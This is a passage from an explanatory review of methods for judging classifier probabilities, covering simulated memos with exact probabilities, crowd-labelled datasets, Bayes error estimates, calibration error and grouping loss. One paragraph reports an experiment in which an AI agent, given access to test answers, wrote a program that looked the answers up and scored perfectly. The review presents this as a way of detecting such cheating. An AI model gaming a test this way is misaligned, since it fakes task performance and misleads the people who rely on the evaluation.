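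One memo describes a theoretical paper with a sound argument, strong evidence and clear writing, but modest novelty and narrow interest. Under the published weights, it scores 12.0. Because adjustments are whole numbers, any negative adjustment leads to rejection. This happens 14 percent of the time, so the true probability of acceptance is 0.86.

If the memo left out the paper's novelty, the true probability would be 0.93, because a reader would have to account for the 52 percent of papers that score higher on novelty. Both values are correct given what their memos include, just as 0.31 and 0.80 were both correct for the patient given one or two test results.

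In the credit-risk simulation, a company defaults if its cash generation, cash buffer and access to refinancing, plus a random adjustment, fall short of its debt payments. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow in a recession, but omits its cash buffer and how much of its debt is due soon. Given what the memo reveals, there is a 45 percent chance that the buffer is small and a 25 percent chance that much of the debt is due soon. The probability that both are true is 0.11, and if they are, the company defaults 97 percent of the time. Including the other combinations brings the total probability of default to 0.123.

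These probabilities apply to the text only if the memo carries exactly the same information as the factors it describes. Dai and colleagues ensured this by giving each level of each factor its own fixed phrase, so that a reader can recover the factors from the memo, and by making the wording depend on nothing else. If two levels of cash flow shared a phrase, a reader couldn't tell them apart. If memos about companies that later defaulted had a gloomier tone, the tone would reveal something about the outcome that the factors don't. In either case, the calculated probability would be wrong for someone reading the memo.

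Each memo also includes eight details that don't affect the true probabilities, such as the number of figures in a paper. A model has to learn to ignore them.

Dai and colleagues made three versions of each simulation by hiding more factors. The Bayes error rises as the memos become less informative.

| Simulation | Overall share of positive outcomes | Bayes error, all eight factors shown | One factor hidden | Two factors hidden |
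|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 24.1% accepted | 0.034 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| Credit risk | 21.1% default | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.167 |

Known probabilities can also expose a model that has memorised the test. In one trial, Dai and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the test answers and asked it to write a program that predicts defaults. The program looked up the answers and got every test label right. Under the true probabilities, its decisions would be right 96.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 97.5 percent for the best possible classifier on those memos.

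The approach takes a lot of manual work, and its rules are invented. A model might do badly because its predictions reflect what it learned about real conferences, which follow different rules from the simulation. The fixed phrases are also much more regular than ordinary writing.

### How sixteen models performed

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on the versions with one hidden factor. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes and then estimated the probability for each of 300 new cases per simulation, in each of three repetitions. Eight of the models were decision models, which return a probability directly through their programming interface. The other eight were generative models, which the researchers asked to write a number between 0 and 1.

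The results concern the probabilities that the models report, which may not be softmax outputs for the class in question. When a language model writes "0.73", it is generating text, and its softmax probabilities for the words "accept" and "reject" could be quite different. A decision model may use a softmax internally, but the returned number alone doesn't show how the model computed it. To test softmax outputs with the same simulations, a researcher could train a classifier on the memos and compare its softmax outputs with the exact probabilities.

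GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two simulations. Both cost $2 per million input tokens, compared with about 4 cents for Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI. More expensive models did not consistently give better estimates. Each simulation had some models that no other model beat on both price and accuracy. Decision models took 10 of these 14 places across the three simulations, and Perplexity Decider was the cheapest model in all three.

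The rankings compare averages over three repetitions without testing for statistical significance, so close results mean little. The rankings also depend on the researchers' decision to change extreme answers to 0.001 or 0.999, which affected 1,149 of 42,300 probabilities, including 731 from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues varied the number of examples for Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model. In the peer-review version, going from no examples to 50 lowered Jev's average KL divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. The published entropy for this version implies that ignoring the memos and always answering 0.241, the overall acceptance rate, would give about 0.36, which is better than Luna's result with 50 examples.

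In credit risk, both models improved with more examples, Jev more than Luna. In the covert-message audits, Jev stayed about the same and Luna did best with no examples. Luna's results varied considerably between repetitions, and the experiment doesn't show why examples hurt it. The task is difficult for any model partly because 50 examples include very few of the possible combinations of factors. Even with two factors hidden, the combinations they include account for only about 4 percent of peer-review cases and 1 percent of credit-risk cases.

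### Asking many people to label the same input

When many people label the same input, the share who choose each class estimates p(y|x), so researchers don't have to invent a rule that sets the probabilities.

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, the best-known image dataset of this kind. The dataset covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide and show animals or vehicles from ten classes. The researchers paid 2,571 online workers $1.50 each to label 200 images apiece, for a total of about $3,900. After removing 14 workers who failed attention checks, they had 511,400 labels, an average of 51 per image.

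Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, did something similar for language. In most of their dataset, ChaosNLI, annotators judged whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither, given a short context. They collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items and paid up to 50 cents for every ten labels, which comes to at most about $23,000. They chose 3,113 of these items because only three of five earlier labels had agreed.

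In one item, workers read that a person is gliding with a huge parachute and judged the statement that the person is "falling to safety". Fifty called it correct and fifty chose "neither". Nie and colleagues compared the share of workers choosing each answer with the softmax outputs of several language models and found that the models did not reproduce these shares. Models that were more accurate on the original labels did not necessarily match the shares better.

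CIFAR-10H contains few such divided cases. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gave each image an uncertainty score based on the human labels, and more than 80 percent of the images scored below 0.1. An average over the whole dataset therefore shows little about how well a network estimates intermediate probabilities.

### What disagreement between people measures

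If 60 percent of workers call an image a cat, that share estimates the probability that another worker from the same pool, given the same instructions, would also say "cat". That probability is p(y|x) if the label of interest is what people say. Peterson and colleagues hoped that such shares would also approximate the probabilities of what an image really shows, but the two can differ.

Suppose that 70 percent of the images that look like a particular blur show cats. If every worker knows this and picks the most likely class, the share of workers choosing "cat" will be 1.0 rather than 0.7. Nie and colleagues told ChaosNLI workers to choose the best category when they felt uncertain. Careless workers have the opposite effect because they create disagreement about clear examples, so Nie and colleagues tested workers before and during the task with items on which nearly everyone agreed.

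The CIFAR-10H labels seem to differ from the true probabilities of the original labels. Ushio and colleagues combined the ten classes into animals and vehicles and used the shares of human votes to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, apart from luck in a finite test set. Their estimate was higher than the 0.05 percent error rate of a Vision Transformer, a modern image network, on the original labels.

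They attribute the mismatch to how the two sets of labels were produced. CIFAR-10's creators found the photographs by searching the internet for class names and then shrank the images, whereas the CIFAR-10H workers saw only the shrunken versions. If the aim is to predict the original label, a network's confidence can be higher than the workers' and still be correct.

### How many labels are enough

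Shares based on few labels per input are also imprecise. If 60 percent of all potential workers would choose a class, the observed share is typically off by 22 percentage points with five labels, 7 with 50 and 5 with 100. Another ChaosNLI item describes a woman wearing headphones and states that she is listening to music. Three of the five original workers called the statement correct, but only 7 of the 100 new ones did. If both groups thought alike, such an original result would occur about 3 times in 1,000. The difference could still be chance, because Nie and colleagues selected disputed items from much larger sets, or the groups may have differed.

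Estimating the true probabilities from a finite number of labels adds error to the comparison even when the classifier is perfect. With K classes and m labels per input, the average KL divergence between the observed label shares and the true probabilities is roughly (K − 1)/(2m), as long as no class is very rare. With three classes, this is about 0.01 for 100 labels and 0.2 for five.

Having few labels per input also makes similar inputs look different. In an example from Dai and colleagues, every input in a group has a true probability of 0.5. If each input gets two labels, a quarter of the inputs will have a share of 0, half will have 0.5 and a quarter will have 1.

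*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) studied how many labels per item are needed for training. Kohli trained a language model on the share of labels in each class for ChaosNLI items, computing the shares from 3 to 100 labels per item. The model's outputs were then compared with the 100-label shares for other items. Training on all 100 labels instead of the majority vote lowered the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.136. Ten labels per item were enough for 87 to 95 percent of this improvement, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. Most language datasets have only three to five labels per item. Ten may be enough for training, which can average out errors across more than 2,000 items, but too few to check the output for a single item.

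The benefit disappears if the test uses only the majority label. On that test, Kohli's model trained on the full vote shares had a calibration error of 0.098, while the one trained on majority votes had an error of 0.036. A model that outputs 0.62 when 62 percent of people agree looks under-confident if the majority answer counts as certainly correct.

### Estimating the Bayes error from repeated labels

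Repeated labels can also show how much error is unavoidable. With two classes, this unavoidable error, called the Bayes error, is the average of the smaller class probability, min(p, 1 − p). Having only one label per case gives a much less direct estimate. In simulations by Dai and colleagues, methods that compare each case with its nearest neighbours often gave ranges entirely above the true Bayes error, even with 4,000 cases.

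Replacing p with the share among m labels makes the estimate too low on average. When p is 0.5, the smaller of the two class probabilities is also 0.5, but the smaller observed share averages 0.25 with two labels, 0.31 with five and 0.44 with 50. Ushio and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks as 1/m when p is well away from 0.5, but only as 1/√m when p is 0.5. Because the bias is always downward, a shortage of labels can't explain why the CIFAR-10H estimate was too high, which supports their explanation that the workers faced a harder task.

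For the animal and vehicle classes, an earlier bound allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is useless because the Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. The new bound is 0.00276, but it assumes that the Bayes error is no more than the Vision Transformer's error rate of 0.0005. That assumption alone limits the downward bias to 0.0005, since an estimate can't be negative. The new bound is more useful when the classes overlap more.

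More labels don't help if the workers' judgments are systematically distorted. Ushio and colleagues therefore combine the shares with one label per input from the source of interest, such as the original CIFAR-10 label. They use isotonic calibration, which sorts the inputs by share and fits probabilities to these labels so that the probabilities never decrease as the share rises. They prove that the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of inputs grows, provided that the shares rank the inputs correctly, even if the shares themselves are too high or too low.

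Calibrated outputs can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error if they don't rank inputs correctly by class probability. For example, if two equally common classes never overlap, the Bayes error is zero, but a model that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated and gives an estimate of 50 percent.

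## Judging the outputs when each input has only one label

Most people who need to check a classifier have a test set with one recorded outcome per case and don't know the true probabilities, so they can judge the outputs only by pooling cases. They usually pool cases with similar outputs, for example by taking all patients with outputs near 0.8 and counting how many are ill.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

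A reliability diagram compares outputs with observed frequencies:

1. Run the classifier on labelled cases that played no part in training or recalibration.
2. Divide the range of outputs into intervals, or bins, and put each case in the bin that contains its output.
3. In each bin, compute the average output and the share of cases that have the label.
4. Plot each bin's share against its average output.

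For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal, except for random variation. Over-confidence puts points below the diagonal at high outputs and above it at low ones. The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average absolute gap between output and share, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 patients.

| Output | Patients | Average output | Share ill | Gap |
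|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.057. This average does not show that the outputs are nearly right for most patients but much too high for patients with outputs above 0.6, who are probably the ones a doctor would treat.

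### How bins, sample size and classes change the result

In wide bins, errors in opposite directions offset each other. In the example, outputs are slightly too low in the first bin and slightly too high in the second. Merging the two bins lowers the calibration error from 0.057 to 0.049, although no output has changed.

Narrow bins contain fewer cases, so chance produces larger gaps. With the bins in the table, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still have a measured error of about 0.02. In small test sets, chance can account for the whole measured error. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins for their 158 cancer patients, which leaves 10 or 11 patients in each. With outputs near 0.5, a perfectly calibrated classifier would then have a measured error of about 0.12. The eleven methods they compared had errors between 0.095 and 0.138, which is not enough to conclude that any method was miscalibrated.

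Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of cases. When most outputs are close to 0 or 1, bins of equal width are almost empty in the middle, while bins with equal numbers of cases can group outputs as different as 0.7 and 0.95. Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that estimates usually converge much faster when the bins depend on the data.

With more than two classes, the result also depends on which outputs are checked. Many published calibration errors cover only the top class. Checking each class separately is stricter but can still miss errors. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a three-class example that passes both checks. When its outputs are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the first class never occurs. When they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the first class occurs 20 percent of the time. Across all cases in which the first class's output is 0.1, that class occurs exactly 10 percent of the time.

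Checking the whole list of outputs would reveal this, but it takes far more data. Ten classes allow 92,378 different lists that sum to one, even when each output is rounded to the nearest tenth. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into three groups to draw such a diagram.

### A calibrated model that ignores its input

Liu and colleagues show with an example why calibration is not enough. Suppose the true probability of a label is 1/4 for half of all inputs and 3/4 for the other half. A model that always outputs 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all inputs have the label, but its output is wrong by 1/4 for every input.

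| | Outputs the true probabilities | Always outputs 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.562 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.131 |

The values are for the whole population, so they have no sampling error. Calibration error is the only measure in the table that doesn't distinguish the two models. KL divergence requires the true probabilities, but the Brier score and cross-entropy need only the labels.

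Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. For an input with true probability p and output q, its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when q = p, and the second doesn't depend on the output. For the model that always outputs 1/2, the terms are 0.0625 and 0.1875.

People often confuse calibrated probabilities with true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues collected examples from well-cited works, including a statement in a 2013 textbook that well-calibrated probabilities must reflect the true likelihood of the event.

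### Splitting a score into three parts

A proper score also measures the part of the error that calibration misses. Write c for the share of cases with the label among all inputs that get the same output q. Averaged over all inputs, the Brier score is then

average of (q − c)² + average of (c − p)² + average of p(1 − p).

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible noise. The derivation expands (q − p)² as (q − c)² + (c − p)² + 2(q − c)(c − p). Among inputs with the same output, q − c is constant and c − p averages zero, so the last term also averages zero. The same split works for cross-entropy, with KL divergences in place of the squares.

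For the group of 1,000 patients, the classifier that uses only test A has a Brier score of 0.0748, which is the sum of a calibration loss of zero, a grouping loss of 0.0364 and noise of 0.0384. Adding test B would remove the grouping loss and cut the score almost in half, but we could not learn this from the outputs and labels alone.

Reducing one loss can increase another. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with decision trees, which sort cases into groups and output each group's share of labels. A tree with a single group has no calibration loss and a grouping loss of 0.15. Smaller groups lower the grouping loss to 0.12 but raise the calibration loss to 0.29, because each share now rests on very few training cases. (These scores add up both classes, which doubles them.)

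According to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), grouping loss is most likely to cause wrong decisions when the calibrated probability is near the decision threshold. The model that always outputs 1/2 is the extreme case when the threshold is also 1/2, because its decisions are then no better than guesses.

### Estimating the grouping loss

The grouping loss depends on p(y|x), which we can't determine from one label per input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound on the loss. Suppose 70 percent of the cases with an output of 0.7 have the label. If we can split these cases into two equal halves, in which 60 and 80 percent have the label, the variance of the true probabilities must be at least 0.1² = 0.01. This is only a lower bound because the probabilities may also vary within each half.

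For image networks, they ask whether the top class is correct, which turns the problem into one with two classes. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Record the network's top output for each test image, whether the top class was correct, and the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, which summarise the image.
2. Split the test images into two halves with the same distribution of outputs.
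3. Sort the images into 15 bins of equal width by output.
4. In each bin, use the first half to fit a decision tree that predicts from the second-to-last layer whether the network is correct. The tree divides the bin into regions, with at least 30 images per region on average.
5. On the second half, compute the share of correct answers in each region and the variance of these shares within each bin.
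6. Subtract the variance that chance would produce.
7. Subtract the variance that arises because each bin contains a range of outputs.
8. Average the results over the bins, weighted by their numbers of images.

Fitting the tree on separate images prevents it from finding regions that differ only by chance. The sixth step is still necessary because the share of correct predictions among 30 images varies by chance, even if the true probabilities are the same. At an average of 70 percent correct, this variation adds about 0.007 to the estimate, which is more than the final estimate for some networks. In simulations with known probabilities, the full procedure came close to the true grouping loss when the regions were small enough, but estimates without the corrections were much too high.

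Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the procedure to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested the networks on new photographs of the same kind and on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. The inputs in the second test differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift. They also recalibrated the outputs with isotonic calibration. The table shows results for six of their 27 networks.

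| Network | ImageNet-R accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) | Grouping loss after recalibration | Grouping loss on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| ViT B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| ViT L-16 | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
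| Inception | 27.3% | 0.200 | 0.006 | 0.009 | −0.007 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.4% | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

(Negative values are possible because of the subtractions.)

These losses are squared errors, so a grouping loss of 0.055 for ConvNeXt Large means that the true chance of a correct answer typically differs by at least 0.23 from the average for images with the same output. Recalibration reduced the calibration loss to nearly zero for every network but hardly changed the grouping loss, because changing a group's output from 0.7 to 0.6 doesn't separate the images within it. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was still strongly over-confident for some kinds of image and under-confident for others. Across the networks, outputs tended to be too low for sketches and too high for embroidery and tattoos, compared with the average.

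A similar pattern appeared in BART, a language model trained to predict whether a question belonged to a given topic. On the five topics it was trained on, the estimated grouping loss was 0.000. On five new topics, the estimated loss was 0.015 both before and after recalibration.

The low estimates of grouping loss on ordinary photographs are weaker evidence of accurate probabilities than they seem. For a clear photograph, the true probability that the network's answer is correct is close to 1 or 0, so a group of such photographs with a calibrated output of 0.7 has a grouping loss of about 0.21. An estimate of 0.002 means that the tree failed to separate the photographs the network got wrong from the rest, not that 0.7 was the right probability for each of them.

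The estimate for ConvNeXt Large was 0.030 when every photograph had artificial snow, compared with 0.016 for a random mix of 19 distortions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that errors from different distortions partly cancel out. A test on a broad mix of shifted data may therefore miss errors that appear under one particular shift.

### Which measures follow the true error

The true risks are known in Liu and colleagues' face dataset, which uses an invented disease, so it shows how well these measures work. The table covers the linear version and gives the true error as a mean square, so 0.0421 for early stopping corresponds to the root mean square of 0.205 reported earlier. Focal loss is a training loss that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

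| Method | Expected calibration error | Brier score | True squared error | Brier score minus true squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels redrawn (best case) | 0.041 | 0.1897 | 0.0114 | 0.1783 |
| CaPE (kernel) | 0.046 | 0.1971 | 0.0174 | 0.1797 |
| Five-network ensemble | 0.043 | 0.1988 | 0.0190 | 0.1798 |
| Platt scaling | 0.043 | 0.2018 | 0.0248 | 0.1770 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.057 | 0.2047 | 0.0273 | 0.1774 |
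| Focal loss | 0.053 | 0.2199 | 0.0413 | 0.1786 |
| Early stopping | 0.123 | 0.2182 | 0.0421 | 0.1761 |

Compared with early stopping, focal loss cut the calibration error by more than half but left the true error almost unchanged. Platt scaling had a slightly lower calibration error than CaPE but a true error more than 40 percent higher. The Brier score followed the true error closely because the irreducible noise in its decomposition was the same for all the methods, which were evaluated on the same faces and outcomes. The estimates of this noise in the last column are all between 0.176 and 0.180.

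Liu and colleagues found that AUC was not a reliable guide to the quality of probability estimates. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher output than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends only on the order of the outputs, so it can't detect over-confidence. In their rain forecasts, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.202 but left the AUC at 0.776.

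The Brier score becomes less useful when differences in true error are small compared with the random variation in the score. In the skewed version, where all risks are low, training with an added calibration penalty gave a slightly better Brier score than temperature scaling (0.1114 against 0.1122) but a worse true squared error (0.0054 against 0.0040). The published uncertainty of each Brier score was about 0.005, several times the difference between the true errors.

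### Comparing models with different accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that comparing the calibration of language models can be misleading when one model is more accurate. Suppose two models report 90 percent confidence in every answer, but one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.30, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33, although their confidence is identical.

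Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and models that reason before answering with the same models without reasoning. They used five sets of questions and three confidence scores: a number the model stated, its estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, and the agreement between its repeated answers. To control for accuracy, they kept only questions that both models got right or both got wrong, reweighted the more accurate model's answers to match the other's accuracy, or had both models judge the same pool of answers.

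These adjustments often changed which model looked better calibrated. They did so in up to 53 percent of the comparisons by size and up to 65 percent of those by reasoning, depending on the confidence score and the adjustment. Of 120 rankings by expected calibration error, only 28.3 percent stayed the same under all three adjustments.

However, a reversal does not prove that the original ranking was wrong. Suppose model A always reports 0.8 and is right 80 percent of the time, while model B always reports 0.7 and is right 60 percent of the time. Model A is perfectly calibrated, and model B has a calibration error of 0.10. Reweighting A's answers to 60 percent accuracy gives A an error of 0.20, so B now appears better. Someone acting on the reported numbers would still be better off with A. The adjusted comparison is useful for checking whether a model's confidence improved for reasons other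 than its accuracy.

The Brier score worked on the face data because every method estimated the probability of the same event, that the person was ill. When language models rate their own answers, each model estimates the probability that its own answer is right. That is a different event for each model, and the irreducible noise can differ too. The same problem arises when researchers compare image classifiers by their top outputs alone. They can avoid it by computing the Brier score over all classes on the same test cases. The noise is then identical for every classifier, and the difference between two classifiers' scores estimates the difference between their true squared errors.

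### What one label per input can establish

If the classes barely overlap, one label per input can be enough to show that the outputs are close to the true probabilities. The expected Brier score is the average of (q − p)² plus label noise, which is never negative, so the average of (q − p)² cannot exceed the score. With two classes and an expected Brier score of 0.01, the root-mean-square difference between the outputs and the true probabilities is at most 0.1. A score of 0.15 guarantees only that this difference is at most 0.39, which is nearly useless.

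When the score is high, an analyst can still use labels to find errors in any group with enough cases, by drawing a separate reliability diagram for patients over 70, for each hospital, or for inputs that lie far from most others. A large gap between the outputs and the label frequencies in one group is good evidence that the outputs there are wrong, even if the overall diagram looks perfect. Multicalibration extends this idea by requiring calibration in every subgroup that an efficient computation can identify. But passing such tests doesn't rule out differences within the groups.

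*Experts Don't Cheat* notes that the grouping loss can be bounded from below but is difficult to bound from above.

With one label per input, a model that always outputs 0.5 can look the same whether its grouping loss is zero or large. For example, every true probability might be 0.5 in one collection of photographs, while in another a fair coin toss fixed each photograph's label in advance, so that every true probability is 0 or 1. If no photograph appears twice, the labels in both collections look like coin tosses. No statistical test can distinguish the collections without a further assumption, such as that similar photographs have similar probabilities. A second, independent label for each photograph would distinguish them, because the two labels would agree about half the time in the first collection and always in the second.

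## An experiment on density, inter-class sparsity and priors

When each input has only one label, we can detect errors in a classifier's probabilities only by pooling enough cases, so the regions where it has seen little data are the hardest to check. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all their data from known distributions, which let them compare a network's softmax outputs with the true probabilities, p(y|x), at any input. They wanted to find out where the outputs depart most from p(y|x), and whether input density, the class prior or inter-class sparsity (how far one class dominates the others at a given input) matters most.

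### Nine thousand small problems

In the one-dimensional study, the inputs of each of the two classes follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and spread. Pan and colleagues tried 9,000 settings of the means, the spreads and the prior, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. For each setting, they drew 10,000 samples, trained a network on them and compared its outputs with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule at points from −35 to 35.

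The experiment measured the error by the absolute difference and by the KL divergence. The plots label both "prediction precision", but a higher value means a worse estimate.

For two classes, the paper defines inter-class sparsity as the gap between their true probabilities, |2p(y=1|x) − 1|. It is 0 when the classes are equally likely and 1 when one is certain.

The prior had little effect on the error. Most of the large errors occurred where density was low and sparsity was high, and Pan and colleagues describe the error as following a power law in each of these two quantities. They call low density and high sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for a large error. "Necessary" is too strong for the result they report, because it would require all large errors to occur there, not just most. They add "not sufficient" because of two settings that they examine in detail.

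### A setting with large errors and one without

In the setting with large errors, class 1 had a mean of −7, a spread of 1 and a prior of 0.6. Class 2 had a mean of 7, a spread of 8 and a prior of 0.4. The network's probability estimates were far off at inputs below −10.

Pan and colleagues call these spreads variances, but their results make more sense if 1 and 8 are standard deviations. The more likely class then changes at −10.1, almost exactly where the network's reported errors begin. If the spreads were variances, class 1 would remain the more likely class down to about −14.9, and errors starting near −10 would be hard to explain. The calculations here therefore use standard deviations in both settings.

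Class 1 is then a narrow peak on the left flank of a much wider class. The true probability of class 1 falls from 0.98 at −7 to 0.001 at −12, because −12 is five standard deviations from the mean of class 1 but only 2.4 from the mean of class 2, even though the mean of class 2 is much further away. The samples provide little evidence of this fall to a network. Only about 75 of the 10,000 lie below −10, about 67 from class 2 and 8 from class 1.

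In the setting with small errors, the classes have means of −2 and 2, equal priors and a spread of 5 each. Pan and colleagues note that inputs below −20 or above 20 also combine low density with high sparsity, yet the error stayed low there.

| Setting | Input | Input density | True probability of class 1 | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads 1 and 8 | −7 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| | −10 | 0.0047 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
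| | −12 | 0.0012 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| | 26 | 0.0012 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Spreads 5 and 5 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| | −10 | 0.013 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| | −20 | 0.00006 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The contrast is stronger than Pan and colleagues describe. In the setting with equal spreads, the density at −20 is about a nineteenth of the density at −12 in the other setting, and we expect fewer than one of the 10,000 samples to fall below −20. Since the network did well where it had practically no data but badly where it had dozens of samples, something other than the amount of data must explain the difference.

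### Linear and quadratic log-odds

The difference shows up in the log-odds. Write π₁ and π₂ for the priors, μ₁ and μ₂ for the means, and σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations. The input density f(x) cancels when we divide one class probability by the other, and taking the logarithm of the remaining terms gives

log-odds of class 1 = log(π₁/π₂) + log(σ₂/σ₁) − (x − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²) + (x − μ₂)²/(2σ₂²).

Multiplying out the squares gives x² a coefficient of 1/(2σ₂²) − 1/(2σ₁²). This is zero only if the standard deviations are equal. With a common standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

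log-odds of class 1 = log(π₁/π₂) + (μ₁ − μ₂)x/σ² − (μ₁² − μ₂²)/(2σ²),

which is a straight line. For means of −2 and 2, a standard deviation of 5 and equal priors, the constants vanish and the log-odds are exactly −0.16x.

When the standard deviations differ, the x² terms don't cancel and the log-odds follow a parabola. For the setting with spreads of 1 and 8, they are approximately

−0.492x² − 7.109x − 21.632.

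The log-odds are positive only between −10.1 and −4.4. As the input decreases from 0, they rise from −21.6 to a peak of 4.0 near −7.2, then fall, crossing zero again at −10.1. Class 2 is therefore the better guess on both sides of the interval where class 1 is. The lecture slides *Gaussian classifiers* call this a discontinuous decision region and derive the same results for inputs with many numbers. In that case the log-odds are linear if the classes share one covariance matrix, which describes the spread in every direction, and generally quadratic if they don't. Tests of classifiers have long included the harder case, in which the classes have different variances. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), which compares ways to recalibrate trained classifiers, lists one such benchmark, ringnorm, which Breiman published in 1998.

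The straight line could explain why the network did well beyond ±20. A model that has learned the right slope from the middle of the data only has to extend the line, so the low density further out does no harm. A logistic regression fitted to those 10,000 samples would typically estimate the slope of −0.16 to within about 0.005. Even at −35, where the true probability of class 1 is 0.996, its output would typically be off by less than 0.001.

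In the setting with unequal spreads, extrapolating from the middle gives the wrong answer. Class 1 becomes more likely as the input falls from −4 to −7, but a network that continued this trend further left would misestimate its probability by almost 1 at −12. To estimate it accurately, the network has to reverse the trend in the region where it has only 75 samples.

The inputs −12 and 26 in the table illustrate the same point within a single setting. Both are 19 away from the mean of class 2, and class 1 contributes almost nothing at either, so they have the same density and practically the same sparsity. About 35 samples lie beyond each of them. Pan and colleagues report the large errors below −10 and mention none on the right. The log-odds strongly favour class 2 from −3 upwards and don't reverse on that side. If the right side was indeed free of large errors, the reversal can explain the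 difference, but density and sparsity can't.

This explanation is still a conjecture. The loss does penalize a network that misses the reversal. Giving class 1 a probability of 0.98 at every input below −10 would raise the average cross-entropy by about 0.025, compared with an average of about 0.098 for the true probabilities. A flexible network that trained for long enough should remove an error of that size. A network's behaviour beyond its data also depends on its activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies. For example, networks with the common ReLU activation eventually continue in straight lines. Pan and colleagues do not report which activation function they used.

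*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) gives more of these details for a small experiment of a similar kind. Its networks have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. The researchers repeated the training with 100 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, to show how much of an error is due to an unlucky start. The true probability always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, and the researchers limited the network's output to the same range, so the output cannot be wrong by more than 0.9, even far from the training data.

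### Why the prior mattered so little

The same formula suggests why the prior had little effect. The prior enters the log-odds only through the constant log(π₁/π₂). Raising the prior of class 1 from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 4.39 to the log-odds at every input, and a network can match this shift by changing the bias term of one logit.

With spreads of 1 and 8, that change in the prior moves the left-hand boundary only from −8.9 to −10.7, whereas making the spreads equal removes it. The spreads change the shape of the function the network has to learn, while the prior only shifts it up or down.

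The range of priors also limits what the result shows. At a prior of 0.1, the rarer class still has about 1,000 of the 10,000 samples, which is plenty for a problem with a single numeric input. The study therefore doesn't cover classes that make up one case in a thousand, where having too few examples is itself a problem.

### The same comparison with images of digits

Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison with images, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nobody knows the distribution of real handwriting, so they built a generator that produces similar images from points on a plane:

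1. Arrange the MNIST training images on a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts similar images close together.
2. Describe the area that each digit occupies by one two-dimensional Gaussian, and give each of the ten digits a prior of 0.1.
3. Train a network, the decoder, to turn the two coordinates of a point back into the image at that point.
4. Draw 60,000 new points from the ten Gaussians and decode them into images.
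5. Train a convolutional network, a type designed for images, to recognise the digits in these images.
6. For points across the plane, compare this network's outputs for the decoded image with the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the point.

The outputs were generally accurate. The errors were largest in areas that Pan and colleagues again describe as low in density and high in sparsity. All ten priors were equal, so the finding about the effect of the prior rests on the one-dimensional study alone.

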